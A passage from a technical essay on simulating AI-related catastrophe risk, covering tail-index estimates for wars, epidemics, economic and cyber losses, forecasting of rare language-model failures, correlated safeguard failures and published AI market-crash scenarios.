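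That figure is very uncertain. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the approximate standard error of ξ as (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of excesses, which is 0.37 with 20 excesses. If σ is held fixed, the probability is 0.04% when ξ is one standard error lower and 0.7% when it is one standard error higher, an 18-fold range.

Zhou shows how easily such a fit can mislead. In a pilot, a language model answered 2,000 prompts, and a classifier scored how toxic each answer was. With 100 answers above the threshold, ξ appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97 when Zhou added noise to the model's inputs. A goodness-of-fit test revealed no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, nearly the same. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes at least 1,570 values above the threshold in each sample.

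Those values near 0.9 were themselves an artifact of the toxicity scale, which has a maximum of 1. Many of the worst answers scored just below that limit. When Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, ξ was between about −0.2 and 0 for all four models tested. An estimate of ξ therefore applies only to the scale on which the analyst measured the harm.

### Wars

Deaths in war are among the best-studied fat tails. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) fits a power law to battle deaths in wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The fit covers the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and gives an exponent of 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07. That exponent is for the probability density. The tail index α is the exponent for the probability of exceeding a given size, which is one lower, or 0.53. A modeler who used 1.53 as the tail index would underestimate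 the probability of a war at least 100 times larger than the threshold by a factor of 100.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a longer and broader record of 565 wars and mass killings from the years 1 to 2015. Each had more than 3,000 casualties, counting both soldiers and civilians. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 events above 25,000 casualties and found ξ = 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12, so α is about 0.67. Both studies therefore estimate α below 1, which implies an infinite mean.

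Historians dispute many of the death tolls. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million dead, and the "Mongol invasions" combine many campaigns over more than a century into one event. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of such errors by drawing each death toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, which hardly changed ξ. They also randomly deleted up to a tenth of the events above the threshold, repeated this 100,000 times, and found that ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the samples.

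These tests handle random errors and gaps well, but they don't correct a bias that shifts the casualty figures for most of the largest early wars in the same direction, as would happen if chroniclers usually exaggerated. The estimate of ξ also depends on whether casualties are scaled to population. With a threshold of 50,000 casualties, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* estimates ξ at 1.59 from the raw numbers and 1.87 after scaling each war to today's world population.

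The kind of war also affects the result. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) finds that the 264 civil wars since 1946 were smaller overall than the interstate wars, with fewer very large ones. A model of the risk of war between AI powers should not take its tail from data that combine the two kinds of war.

### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC with at least 1,000 deaths each. About 25 of them killed more than 200,000 people. Fitting these gives ξ = 1.62 (α = 0.62), but the standard error of 0.52 is large.

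Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed the data and found that a lognormal distribution fits them equally well. A lognormal has a finite mean, and its ξ is zero in the limit, but a fit at any threshold within the data will suggest a fat tail. Corral found that the estimated α keeps rising with the threshold, so it fails the stability check, as it would if the data were lognormal. A power law described the data as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than 350,000 deaths.

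Whether epidemic deaths follow a lognormal or a power law matters less for a simulation than for the theory. Among epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths, Corral's lognormal gives a 1.6% chance of more than 100 million deaths, and Cirillo and Taleb's power law gives about the same. For more than a billion deaths, the lognormal gives 0.25% and the power law 0.4%. The lognormal is so wide (its logarithm has a standard deviation of 3.58) that it gives extreme death tolls nearly as much probability as the power law does over the range that matters. A modeler who chose a lognormal out of caution about fat tails, but gave it a much smaller spread, would get much lower probabilities.

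In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured the intensity of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, defined as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Their fit gives ξ = 1.40 and α = 0.71. The estimate stayed stable as they varied the threshold over a 40-fold range, and random errors of up to 50% in the historical figures did not overturn it. This is stronger evidence for a fat tail than the 72 epidemics provide, although it concerns a different measure.

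The study ends in 1945 because vaccines and treatments changed the course of later epidemics. Using its tail for the present assumes that a new disease would spread without vaccines or treatments to slow it. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extrapolated that a pandemic that kills most of the world's population now occurs on average at least every 12,000 years, if a vaccine takes a year to arrive. To kill half of humanity in a year, an epidemic would have to be almost 90 times as intense as the 1918–1920 influenza, the most intense in the record.

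### Harms that cannot exceed the world's population

No war or epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is finite even when the fitted α is below 1. Cirillo and Taleb handle this in both studies by transforming the data before fitting. If Y is the death toll, L the lowest toll considered and H the world's population, they calculate

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

Z has no upper limit, so a generalized Pareto distribution can describe it. Far below the limit, the transformation changes almost nothing. With H at 7.2 billion, the 73 million deaths of the Second World War become 73.4 million. Half the world's population, 3.6 billion, becomes 5 billion, and the whole population becomes infinity. A simulation can draw Z and convert it back with

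Y = H − (H − L) × e^((L − Z)/H),

which never exceeds H.

The method also yields a finite mean, which Cirillo and Taleb call the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the sample. For wars with more than 145,000 casualties, scaled to today's population, the shadow mean is 37 million, while the average of the recorded wars is 18 million.

The transformation keeps simulated deaths from exceeding the world population, but it doesn't make the extrapolation reliable. Roughly two-thirds of the shadow mean for wars under the fitted formula comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any in the record. The fit for epidemics implies that about one in 2,300 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths would kill more than 99% of all people. No data support or refute that number. Such a disease might be biologically impossible, or deliberate design might make it more likely than it is in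 nature.

### Economic disasters and cyber losses

Economic declines need a similar transformation, since output can't fall by more than 100%. *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Jin, 2011) replaces each proportional decline b with z = 1/(1 − b), the ratio of normal to disaster income. A 50% fall gives z = 2 and a 90% fall gives z = 10. The paper's data, some of which go back to 1870, contain 99 declines of about 10% or more in consumption per person, across 24 countries, and 157 in GDP per person, across 36 countries.

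Barro and Jin first fitted a single power law, which gave an α of 6.3 for consumption and 6.9 for GDP but predicted too few of the largest disasters. They then allowed the power to change at a cutoff. For falls in consumption above the 27.5% cutoff, α was 4.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 6.1. Only 22 disasters exceeded the cutoff. The estimate in an earlier draft was near 5.

In *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, the economist Robin Hanson used that earlier estimate to argue that economic downturns lack the long tails of wars and pandemics. The data support this for downturns of the kinds already seen. With an α of 4.2, a given country would lose 90% of its consumption about once every half a million years. At the low end of the confidence interval for α, this would happen about 20 times as often, which is still rare.

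But Barro and Jin point out that their data can't exclude a separate class of "super disasters" with a much fatter tail. If such a disaster had a 0.01% chance of occurring each year, there would be about a 61% chance that 5,000 annual observations included none. The largest disasters are also the most likely to be missing from the statistics, because governments had collapsed or were at war. And a record of national downturns is weak evidence about a shock that hits every country at once, as a failure of widely used AI systems might.

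Estimates for cyber losses are closer to those for wars. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 from work by Eling and co-authors. For banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures, it reports values from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines. Six were below 1, but only two significantly so.

These figures mostly come from losses at single organizations, but an AI scenario is more likely to involve a cyberattack that harms thousands of firms at once. According to *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), nobody had published a good estimate of the power law for such catastrophes, because too few have occurred. The study estimates it from smaller events, which it calls "kittens", by assuming that small and large events follow the same power law. It finds this assumption plausible and extrapolates to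 losses of $100 billion and more. If the largest attacks work differently, for example because they spread through software that everyone uses, smaller events will be a poor guide to their losses.

| Harm | Study | Events in the fitted tail | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths, wars between states | Clauset | 51 | 0.53 |
| Casualties, wars and mass killings | Cirillo and Taleb | 331 | 0.67 |
| Deaths, epidemics | Cirillo and Taleb | about 25 | 0.62 |
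| Intensity, epidemics | Marani and colleagues | about 150 | 0.71 |
| Falls in national consumption, as 1/(1 − b) | Barro and Jin | 22 | 4.2 |
| Cyber losses | Eling and co-authors, in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* | not given | 0.6–0.7 |

The consumption row is not directly comparable with the others because of its transformed scale.

### How uncertainty about a parameter fattens a tail

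A tail can be fat because the world produces extreme events or because the modeler doesn't know a parameter. The standard example of the second case is a normal distribution with an unknown variance. The tail would be thin if the modeler knew the variance, but some extreme values become much more probable if the variance might be larger than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible variances, with the usual assumptions about them, gives a Student t distribution, which has a fat tail with a tail index equal to its degrees of freedom.

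Suppose a modeler has ten observations of a normally distributed driver and estimates its mean and variance from them. The right distribution for the next value is a slightly widened t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. The chance that the next value lies more than five estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean is then about one in 2,000. A normal distribution with the same estimated mean and variance gives a chance of one in 3.5 million.

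A simulation can include this uncertainty without a new formula. In each run, it first draws the variance from the range the data allow, then draws the driver's value using that variance. It can draw the tail index the same way. Suppose α is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3. The probability that a loss beyond the threshold is more than 100 times the threshold is then about 0.05%, the average of 0.1% and 0.0001%. Using the average index of 2.25 in every run would give 0.003%.

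Growth rates need particular care, because models of AI progress often compound them. If a driver has a t distribution and the model exponentiates it, the result has an infinite mean, regardless of the degrees of freedom.

### The dismal theorem and averages that depend on a few runs

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this kind of uncertainty is a problem for cost-benefit analysis. When a parameter of the climate system is uncertain, data can narrow the uncertainty, but the distribution of outcomes keeps a fattened tail. In a common economic model, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. If that value rises faster than the probability of such low consumption falls, the expected loss is infinite, and society should apparently pay almost anything to avoid the risk. Weitzman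 called this result the dismal theorem.

Under Barro and Jin's power law, if the value of an extra dollar grows as z^γ, where γ measures risk aversion, its average is finite only when α is greater than γ. Their estimates, an α of about 4 and a γ of about 3, satisfy this condition, but they chose γ to match a finite return on stocks, so this doesn't test the theorem.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but concluded that the theorem's conditions don't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. For example, any limit on the possible loss makes the average loss finite. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular formulation.

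Nordhaus is right that an infinite average is a property of the assumptions. Limiting losses makes the average finite, but that average may depend almost entirely on the limit, which nobody has estimated. Suppose z has an α of 2, starting from z = 1, and the harm grows as z³. The average harm is about 200 if consumption can fall by at most 99%, and about 2,000 if it can fall by up to 99.9%.

A simulation always returns a finite average, which can hide this dependence. The ratio of the largest result to the sum of all results reveals it. If the mean is finite, this ratio should approach zero as the number of runs grows. With a tail index of 0.67, the sum averages only about three times the largest result however many runs there are, so more runs won't stabilize the average. The probability of passing a stated threshold is much more stable. A modeler who needs an average should report how it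 changes with the limit.

### Forecasting rare behavior of AI models

AI models offer something that wars and epidemics don't: an analyst can test them thousands of times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme-value theory to predict failures that a small test would miss. For each query, they measured the probability that the model responds with some unwanted behavior, even if it almost never does. They converted each probability p into a score,

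ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of their rarity on the other axis. A straight line on this scale corresponds to ξ = 0.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a score of −2, which means a 0.06% chance of the behavior, and the worst in 1,000 has a score of −1.5, or 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score. Extending the line gives a predicted chance of 6.6% for the worst query in 10,000, 19% for the worst in 100,000 and 37% for the worst in a million.

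Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed badly. It did better on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions such as seeking power, where its average error was 5 percentage points.

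The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may apply it in new ways. Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, but a widely used model may answer billions of queries a day.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also forecast the worst of n future queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. This formula assumes the queries are independent, so it no longer holds if users copy a successful attack from each other.

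Forecasts can fail even when the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) randomly split real user prompts marked as toxic into a small test set and a larger set representing later use. They used the test set to forecast the highest probability that any prompt in the larger set would produce a response beginning with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated this probability for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

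Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to tails that aren't straight lines on the chosen scale, or to tests that lack a rare kind of input that produces the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. If the scores on common prompts carry no information about the rare kind, no forecasting method can predict the failures. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models to have more predictable tails. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model has to protect a password.

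These studies forecast how a model responds to a query. A scenario simulation could use such a forecast for part of the "failed safeguards" driver, but it would still have to model how a bad response leads to harm.

### Records of AI incidents

No comparable estimate exists for the harm that AI incidents cause. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found that the number of reports per incident has a power-law tail with an exponent of about 2.53. Report counts measure media attention rather than harm, and an embarrassing chatbot reply can get more coverage than a costly failure that a company keeps quiet.

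The MIT AI Incident Tracker does rate severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses its ratings of 1,498 incidents on ten kinds of harm and treats them as ordinal, so they rank incidents by severity but don't measure the differences between them. A rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a rating of 2, so an analyst can't use the ratings to calculate excesses over a threshold or fit ξ to those excesses.

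Insurers would like to use records of cyber incidents to choose the tail for AI agents' losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its categories of loss against 10,037 public cyber incidents but declines to estimate claim rates for AI agents from them. That seems right, because losses are changing as companies give AI systems more important work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest loss from a single incident appears to be rising, from a wrong answer about an airline's refunds to lawsuits over deaths. A distribution fitted to early incidents would therefore have too thin a tail for later ones.

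### When the record cannot supply the tail

Extreme-value fitting fails when there are too few large events, when the process that produces them changes, or when the feared catastrophe is unlike anything in the historical data. Each problem needs a different response.

If there are only a few events, the modeler can still use the fitted shape but draw a new ξ in each run to reflect the uncertainty in the fit. If there are no usable events, a range of tail indices from comparable harms is better than one value. For example, to simulate deaths from a new kind of disaster, the modeler could run the model with an α of 0.6, 1 and 2, capping deaths at the world's population. If all three values lead to the same decision, the modeler doesn't need a better estimate of α.

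If the process changes, modeling how often events happen separately from how large they are helps. Marani and colleagues kept the distribution of epidemic intensity fixed but let the number of epidemics vary, because that number had changed ninefold over the centuries. Their estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.27% to 1.9%. A modeler could similarly let the number of AI incidents grow with AI use, but would also have to let the size of the incidents grow.

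A quiet period is weak evidence that a process has changed. Cirillo and Taleb found that wars with at least 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at this rate, there is a 52% chance of going 60 years without one, so we can't conclude from the decades since the last such war that the world has become safer. Several years without an AI catastrophe are even weaker evidence of safety.

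The hardest case is a catastrophe with no precedent. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones. With advanced AI, they argue, analysts can't list all the events that need probabilities. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each, in repeated rounds. The US government already asks insurers to estimate losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta, the scenario it used in 2024.

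A simulation can include such scenarios as a separate component beside the fitted tail, with its own probability and distribution of sizes. This follows the logic of Barro and Jin's super disasters. Suppose the fitted tail gives a 0.01% yearly chance of more than a billion deaths, and written scenarios add 0.1%. Then 91% of the risk comes from expert judgment, and the modeler should report the two parts separately so that nobody mistakes the total for a statistical estimate. Each driver's tail is also only a marginal distribution, so even a good fit for every driver doesn't show how often their extremes coincide.

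## Linking drivers through shared causes and feedback

When several extremes coincide, an analyst can often name the reason. For example, a race between AI developers might speed up progress, attract too much borrowed money and cut safety testing short. It is better to put the race itself into the model and let it change the probabilities of all three drivers than to give the drivers a correlation, and to keep statistical correlation for dependence that no known cause explains. A correlation doesn't include the reason drivers move together, so the analyst can't use it to predict what would happen if that reason went away. The shared factor in the credit models had the same defect.

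*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also recommends first mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating probabilities that account for the links between those steps. It argues that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events, and that analysts often choose what to quantify by what they can already measure, such as a model's test scores.

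### Drawing the causes first

The method has four steps:

1. List every cause that could move two or more drivers.
2. In each run, draw these causes before anything else.
3. Draw each driver from a distribution that depends on the causes already drawn.
4. Divide the run into years, and let the results of one year change the probabilities for the next.

For the first step, the analyst can take the drivers in pairs and ask what would make both more likely, or one more likely and the other less likely. The table lists some possible shared causes for the three-driver example.

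| Shared cause | AI progress | Economic shock | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between developers | Faster | More likely, after overinvestment | Weaker, with less testing |
| Sharp rise in interest rates | Slower, as funding dries up | More likely | Weaker if companies cut safety budgets |
| Many firms using the same few AI models | Little effect | More likely, as one fault hits many firms | Weaker if one flaw defeats several checks |
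| War that cuts off the supply of chips | Slower | More likely | Uncertain |

An AI race makes both fast progress and an economic shock more likely, but a rise in interest rates or a war makes a shock more likely and fast progress less likely. A single correlation between progress and shocks would average over these causes and would not accurately describe the effect of any one of them.

### A race between developers in the three-driver example

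Suppose a race is under way in 20% of runs. During a race, each of the three drivers has a 40% chance of occurring, and without one it has a 2.5% chance. Once the computer has drawn the regime, it draws the drivers independently. The results are:

P(one given driver) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 10%

P(two given drivers) = 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 3.25%

P(all three) = 0.2 × 0.4³ + 0.8 × 0.025³ = 1.3%.

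Each driver has the same overall probability as before, and any two occur together almost exactly as often as under the Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. All three occur together in 1.3% of runs instead of 1.6%. Under the Gaussian copula, an extreme value of the shared factor makes every driver almost certain, but here no driver's probability rises above 40%.

Other regimes would match the same marginal and pairwise probabilities. The next table varies how common the race is and adjusts the drivers' conditional probabilities to keep those values fixed.

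| Chance of a race | Each driver in a race | Each driver otherwise | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 6.6% | 3.25% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 55% | 5% | 3.25% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5% | 3.25% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 33% | 0.2% | 3.25% | 1.1% |

A rare, intense regime produces twice as many catastrophes as a common, mild one. Modeling a shared cause therefore still requires guesswork, and an analyst who models a race has to justify more numbers than one who picks a correlation. But these numbers have a meaning outside the model. An expert on AI companies can say something useful about how often safeguards would fail during a race, but probably can't say anything useful about the correlation between two normally distributed scores.

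The regime also lets the analyst test policies. If an agreement between governments halved the chance of a race to 10%, the probability of catastrophe would also halve, to 0.64%. It would fall by the same amount if the chance of a race stayed at 20% but better testing cut the failure rate of safeguards during a race from 40% to 20%. The analyst could not calculate either figure from a correlation of 0.5 alone. Halving the chance of a race would lower each driver's own probability to 6.25% and also change the correlation between the drivers, by an amount that the analyst could find only by modeling the race.

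This use of the model requires the race to be a cause of the danger. If a technical breakthrough both started the race and made the new systems hard to control, an agreement that stopped the race would leave part of the danger in place. The simulated runs would look the same in either case, so the analyst needs other evidence for the direction of the effect.

### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers in the nuclear industry face a similar problem with backup equipment. Two pumps may both be reliable, but one flood or one maintenance error can disable both. The beta-factor method handles this with a single number, β, the share of each component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If each component fails with probability Q, then

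P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

Suppose two AI safeguards each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.01% of cases. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together in about 0.11% of cases, which is about eleven times as often. Shared causes account for 0.1%, and separate failures that happen to coincide account for the other 0.0081%.

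Almost all of that comes from the shared failures, so adding more safeguards of the same kind hardly helps. A third safeguard would cut the chance that all of them fail from 0.108% to 0.100%. If failures were independent, it would cut that chance a hundredfold. Keeping two safeguards but halving β to 0.05 would lower the chance to 0.06%.

Nuclear engineers can estimate β from records of equipment failures, but AI safeguards have no comparable record. An analyst can still try several values. In this example, a β of 1% gives joint failure in 0.02% of cases and a β of 30% gives 0.3%, so the choice of β affects the result more than most improvements to either safeguard would. The method also assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which is too pessimistic for a large set of varied safeguards. It may be too optimistic about attackers, because someone who has got past one safeguard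 will try to get past the next.

### Evidence of shared causes in AI systems

If developers use one language model to check another, they will catch fewer errors when both models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three equally likely wrong answers, two models that err independently would give the same one a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

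The 60% measures agreement among cases where both models have already failed, so it is not an estimate of β, which depends on how often one fails when the other does. Test questions also differ from attempts to get around a safeguard. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that a monitor is independent just because it comes from a different company.

Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one event will cause many claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build their products on. A defect at one of these providers could therefore affect thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers can't easily see this exposure, because most of it lies in cyber and liability policies written without AI agents in mind.

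Suppose 300 insured firms use the same model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a year. The insurer expects three claims a year whether the failures are independent or all come from a single defect in the model. If they are independent, the chance of more than ten claims in a year is about 0.03%. If they all come from the defect, the insurer has a 1% chance of 300 claims and a 99% chance of none, so in most years its records would look better than if the failures were independent.

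*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies the same problem for AI agents, which take actions instead of only giving answers. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the US Federal Reserve system, writing in a personal capacity. In their mathematical model, agents built on one foundation model have a minimum level of extreme loss, however many agents there are. This is much like the variance that remains when losses on many insured houses are slightly correlated.

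They also identify two kinds of dependence that a fixed β would miss. Agents may copy each other's actions more under stress, which links them even if they run on different models. And as more firms adopt the same model, it becomes a more valuable target, so a shared failure can become more likely as well as more widespread. An analyst who lets AI use grow during a simulation should consider raising both the probability of a shared failure and the number of firms it hits.

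Nagaraj and Lee chose their parameters for illustration, so their work supports the structure of such a model but not any particular estimate of losses. They conclude that only prevention, not monitoring, can reduce the risk of irreversible harm. This conclusion depends on their assumption that no reviewer can intercept an irreversible action in time, which may hold for a fast cyberattack but not for a decision that takes weeks to carry out.

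### Published scenarios of an AI crash

Several institutions have described how a fall in AI-related shares would affect the economy. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, assesses the risks around the IMF's main forecast. According to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, the IMF considered three futures for AI. In one, AI raises productivity, and growth is strong with low inflation. In another, AI works as hoped but chipmakers can't meet demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before the benefits arrive. In the worst, AI or its profits disappoint, investment falls, share prices plunge, and world growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower. The IMF stressed that the crash is not a forecast and did not say which of the three was most likely.

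The rating agency Fitch examined a scenario in which share prices fall 35% in the US over six months and 15% elsewhere (Investment Executive, *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*). In that scenario, the US economy goes into recession, and world growth drops below 1% in 2027 if AI investment also shrinks (Times of Oman, *AI-driven market correction could push US into recession, global growth below 1%*, 2026).

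*Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) estimates how much less households would spend after stock market falls of 25%, 35% and 50%. S&P Global (2025) ran a scenario in which heavily indebted technology companies default after AI shares collapse. *The Economic Outlook* (Zandi, 2026), by the chief economist of Moody's Analytics, describes a milder crash in which AI companies struggle to service their debts.

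| Scenario | Fall in US share prices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | Steep | World growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |
| Fitch | 35% | US recession, world growth below 1% in 2027 |
| Mitra and Rapach | 25%, 35% and 50% | Large falls in US consumption |
| S&P Global | More than 50% | More than 2.5 million US jobs lost, but no US recession |
| Zandi | About 25% | Short, shallow US recession |

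The largest fall in the table causes no recession, while a fall half as large does. The outcomes differ because the institutions use different equations to connect share prices to output, and make different assumptions about debt and how central banks will respond. An analyst should therefore take the market fall and its economic effects from the same scenario. Combining S&P Global's fall with the economic response in Zandi's scenario would produce a slump that neither institution has described.

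The definition of a "severe economic shock" also needs care. The Fitch and S&P Global scenarios both qualify if it means a 35% fall in share prices, but only Fitch's qualifies if it means a recession.

Mitra and Rapach count five declines of more than 25% in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since the middle of the twentieth century. They also find that consumption now responds more strongly to stock market wealth than it used to, so a model fitted to all the earlier declines could underestimate the damage from the next one.

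Most of these scenarios give sizes without probabilities, which the analyst has to add separately. Zandi's presentation is an exception. It gives a 25% probability that AI "falls flat" (the crash in the table), a 20% probability of an upheaval in the job market and a 10% probability of a productivity boom that benefits most people. It also plots more than 25 risks by likelihood and severity, including a sell-off in AI stocks, large job losses from AI, a major cyberattack and a collapse in private lending. The chart describes each risk separately, so a simulation that drew the risks independently from it would miss that an AI sell-off could set off several of the others.

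### Economic shocks from both slow and fast progress

In Zandi's three scenarios, recession depends on AI progress in an unusual way, since it can follow either disappointing or fast progress. If AI falls flat, investors lose money and borrowers default. In the job market upheaval, AI improves quickly and companies cut staff faster than new jobs appear. Only the productivity boom combines fast progress with a healthy economy.

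Suppose that no recession occurs in the remaining 45% of cases. The chance of a recession is then 45% overall, but 67% if progress is fast (20% out of 30%). Now score progress as −1 when AI falls flat, 1 when it is fast and 0 otherwise. The correlation between progress and recession is about −0.2. A Gaussian copula with this correlation would make recessions less likely than average during fast progress, whereas Zandi's probabilities make them considerably more likely. His scenarios follow much the same pattern as the earlier, seemingly contrived example in which shocks followed both slow and fast progress.

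A causal model avoids this error by giving each route its own link. For example, fast progress can lead to a shock through the labor market. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports an estimate by Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, that AI will affect about 40% of jobs worldwide. That figure includes jobs that AI improves as well as those it downgrades or eliminates, so it is a measure of exposure, not a forecast of unemployment.

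Fast progress can also raise the risk of cyberattacks, although the same models help defenders. In October 2026, the IMF named cyberattacks as one of three growing threats to financial stability, along with a fall in AI-related assets and a jump in government bond yields. It pointed out that an AI program running out of control, or a devastating AI-enabled attack, could weaken investors' confidence in the technology. In the three-driver example, this can link failed safeguards to the economic shock even without a race.

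The financial threats also reinforce each other. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) explain in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that higher government bond yields can lower the value of AI companies, because investors discount future profits more heavily. AI companies' heavy borrowing may in turn compete with governments for investors' money and push yields up, according to the IMF report that 后 (2026) summarizes for the Chinese news outlet Yicai in *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*.

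Links between the companies add to the danger. Vamvakidis and Wu describe "circular" deals, in which one AI company finances another that has promised to buy its products. A review of 14 such deals since 2023 found about $300 billion in equity investment and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue. If a company that received the money gets into trouble, its financier loses both the investment and the expected sales. A simulation that drew the two companies' outcomes independently would treat their losses as a coincidence.

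Other economic conditions can also make a shock more damaging. Kurtenbach reports that IMF economists say the AI boom is offsetting the damage from high oil and gas prices. An AI crash would remove that support, so an energy shock and a crash together could cause more damage than the sum of what each would cause in normal times. Correlating the two shocks makes them coincide more often but doesn't add this extra damage, which belongs in the equations that turn drivers into outcomes.

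The IMF's stress test of the world's banks combined higher energy prices, inflation and bond yields with an AI-led market fall in one adverse scenario. The banking system as a whole withstood it, but a large share of banks were vulnerable. An analyst can make a similar combination one of the regimes in a simulation.

### When one driver makes another less likely

A market crash might also make the world safer from AI for a time, because the next generation of AI systems would probably arrive later if investors stopped funding data centers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on course to raise their combined capital spending by more than 75% in 2026, to $700 billion, according to Fitch figures in The Standard's *Fitch warns AI market correction emerging as major global credit risk*.

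This negative link can coexist with a positive overall correlation. In the race regime, each driver has a 40% chance. If a shock halves the chance of fast progress to 20%, the chance without a shock must be 53% to keep the overall chance in a race at 40%. Catastrophe becomes half as likely, at 0.64%. Yet fast progress and a shock still coincide in 1.65% of all runs, compared with 1% under independence, because the race makes both more likely. Someone looking only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that shocks and progress reinforce each other.

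The size of the reduction depends on timing and on the crash's other effects. The next table adds two complications and again keeps each driver at 40% during a race.

| Links within the race | All three drivers occur |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| A shock halves the chance of fast progress | 0.6% |
| Half of the shocks come too late to slow progress | 1.0% |
| In addition, safeguards fail 60% of the time after a shock | 1.4% |

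A crash can't undo progress that has already happened, so a late crash gives less protection. Companies short of money might also cut their safety teams or release products before they are ready. In the last row, that effect outweighs the benefit of slower progress. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether a crash raises or lowers risk overall can depend on links with little evidence behind them.

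### Feedback from one year to the next

The order of events matters in these cases, so a simulation needs to move through time and include a rule for how long a regime lasts. If each year independently has a 20% chance of being a race year, 89% of ten-year runs contain at least one. If a race instead has a 5% chance of starting each year and, once under way, a 20% chance of ending, race years still make up 20% of the total in the long run, but only about half of ten-year runs contain one. Each race lasts five years on average, so the bad years cluster, and companies and governments have less time to recover between them.

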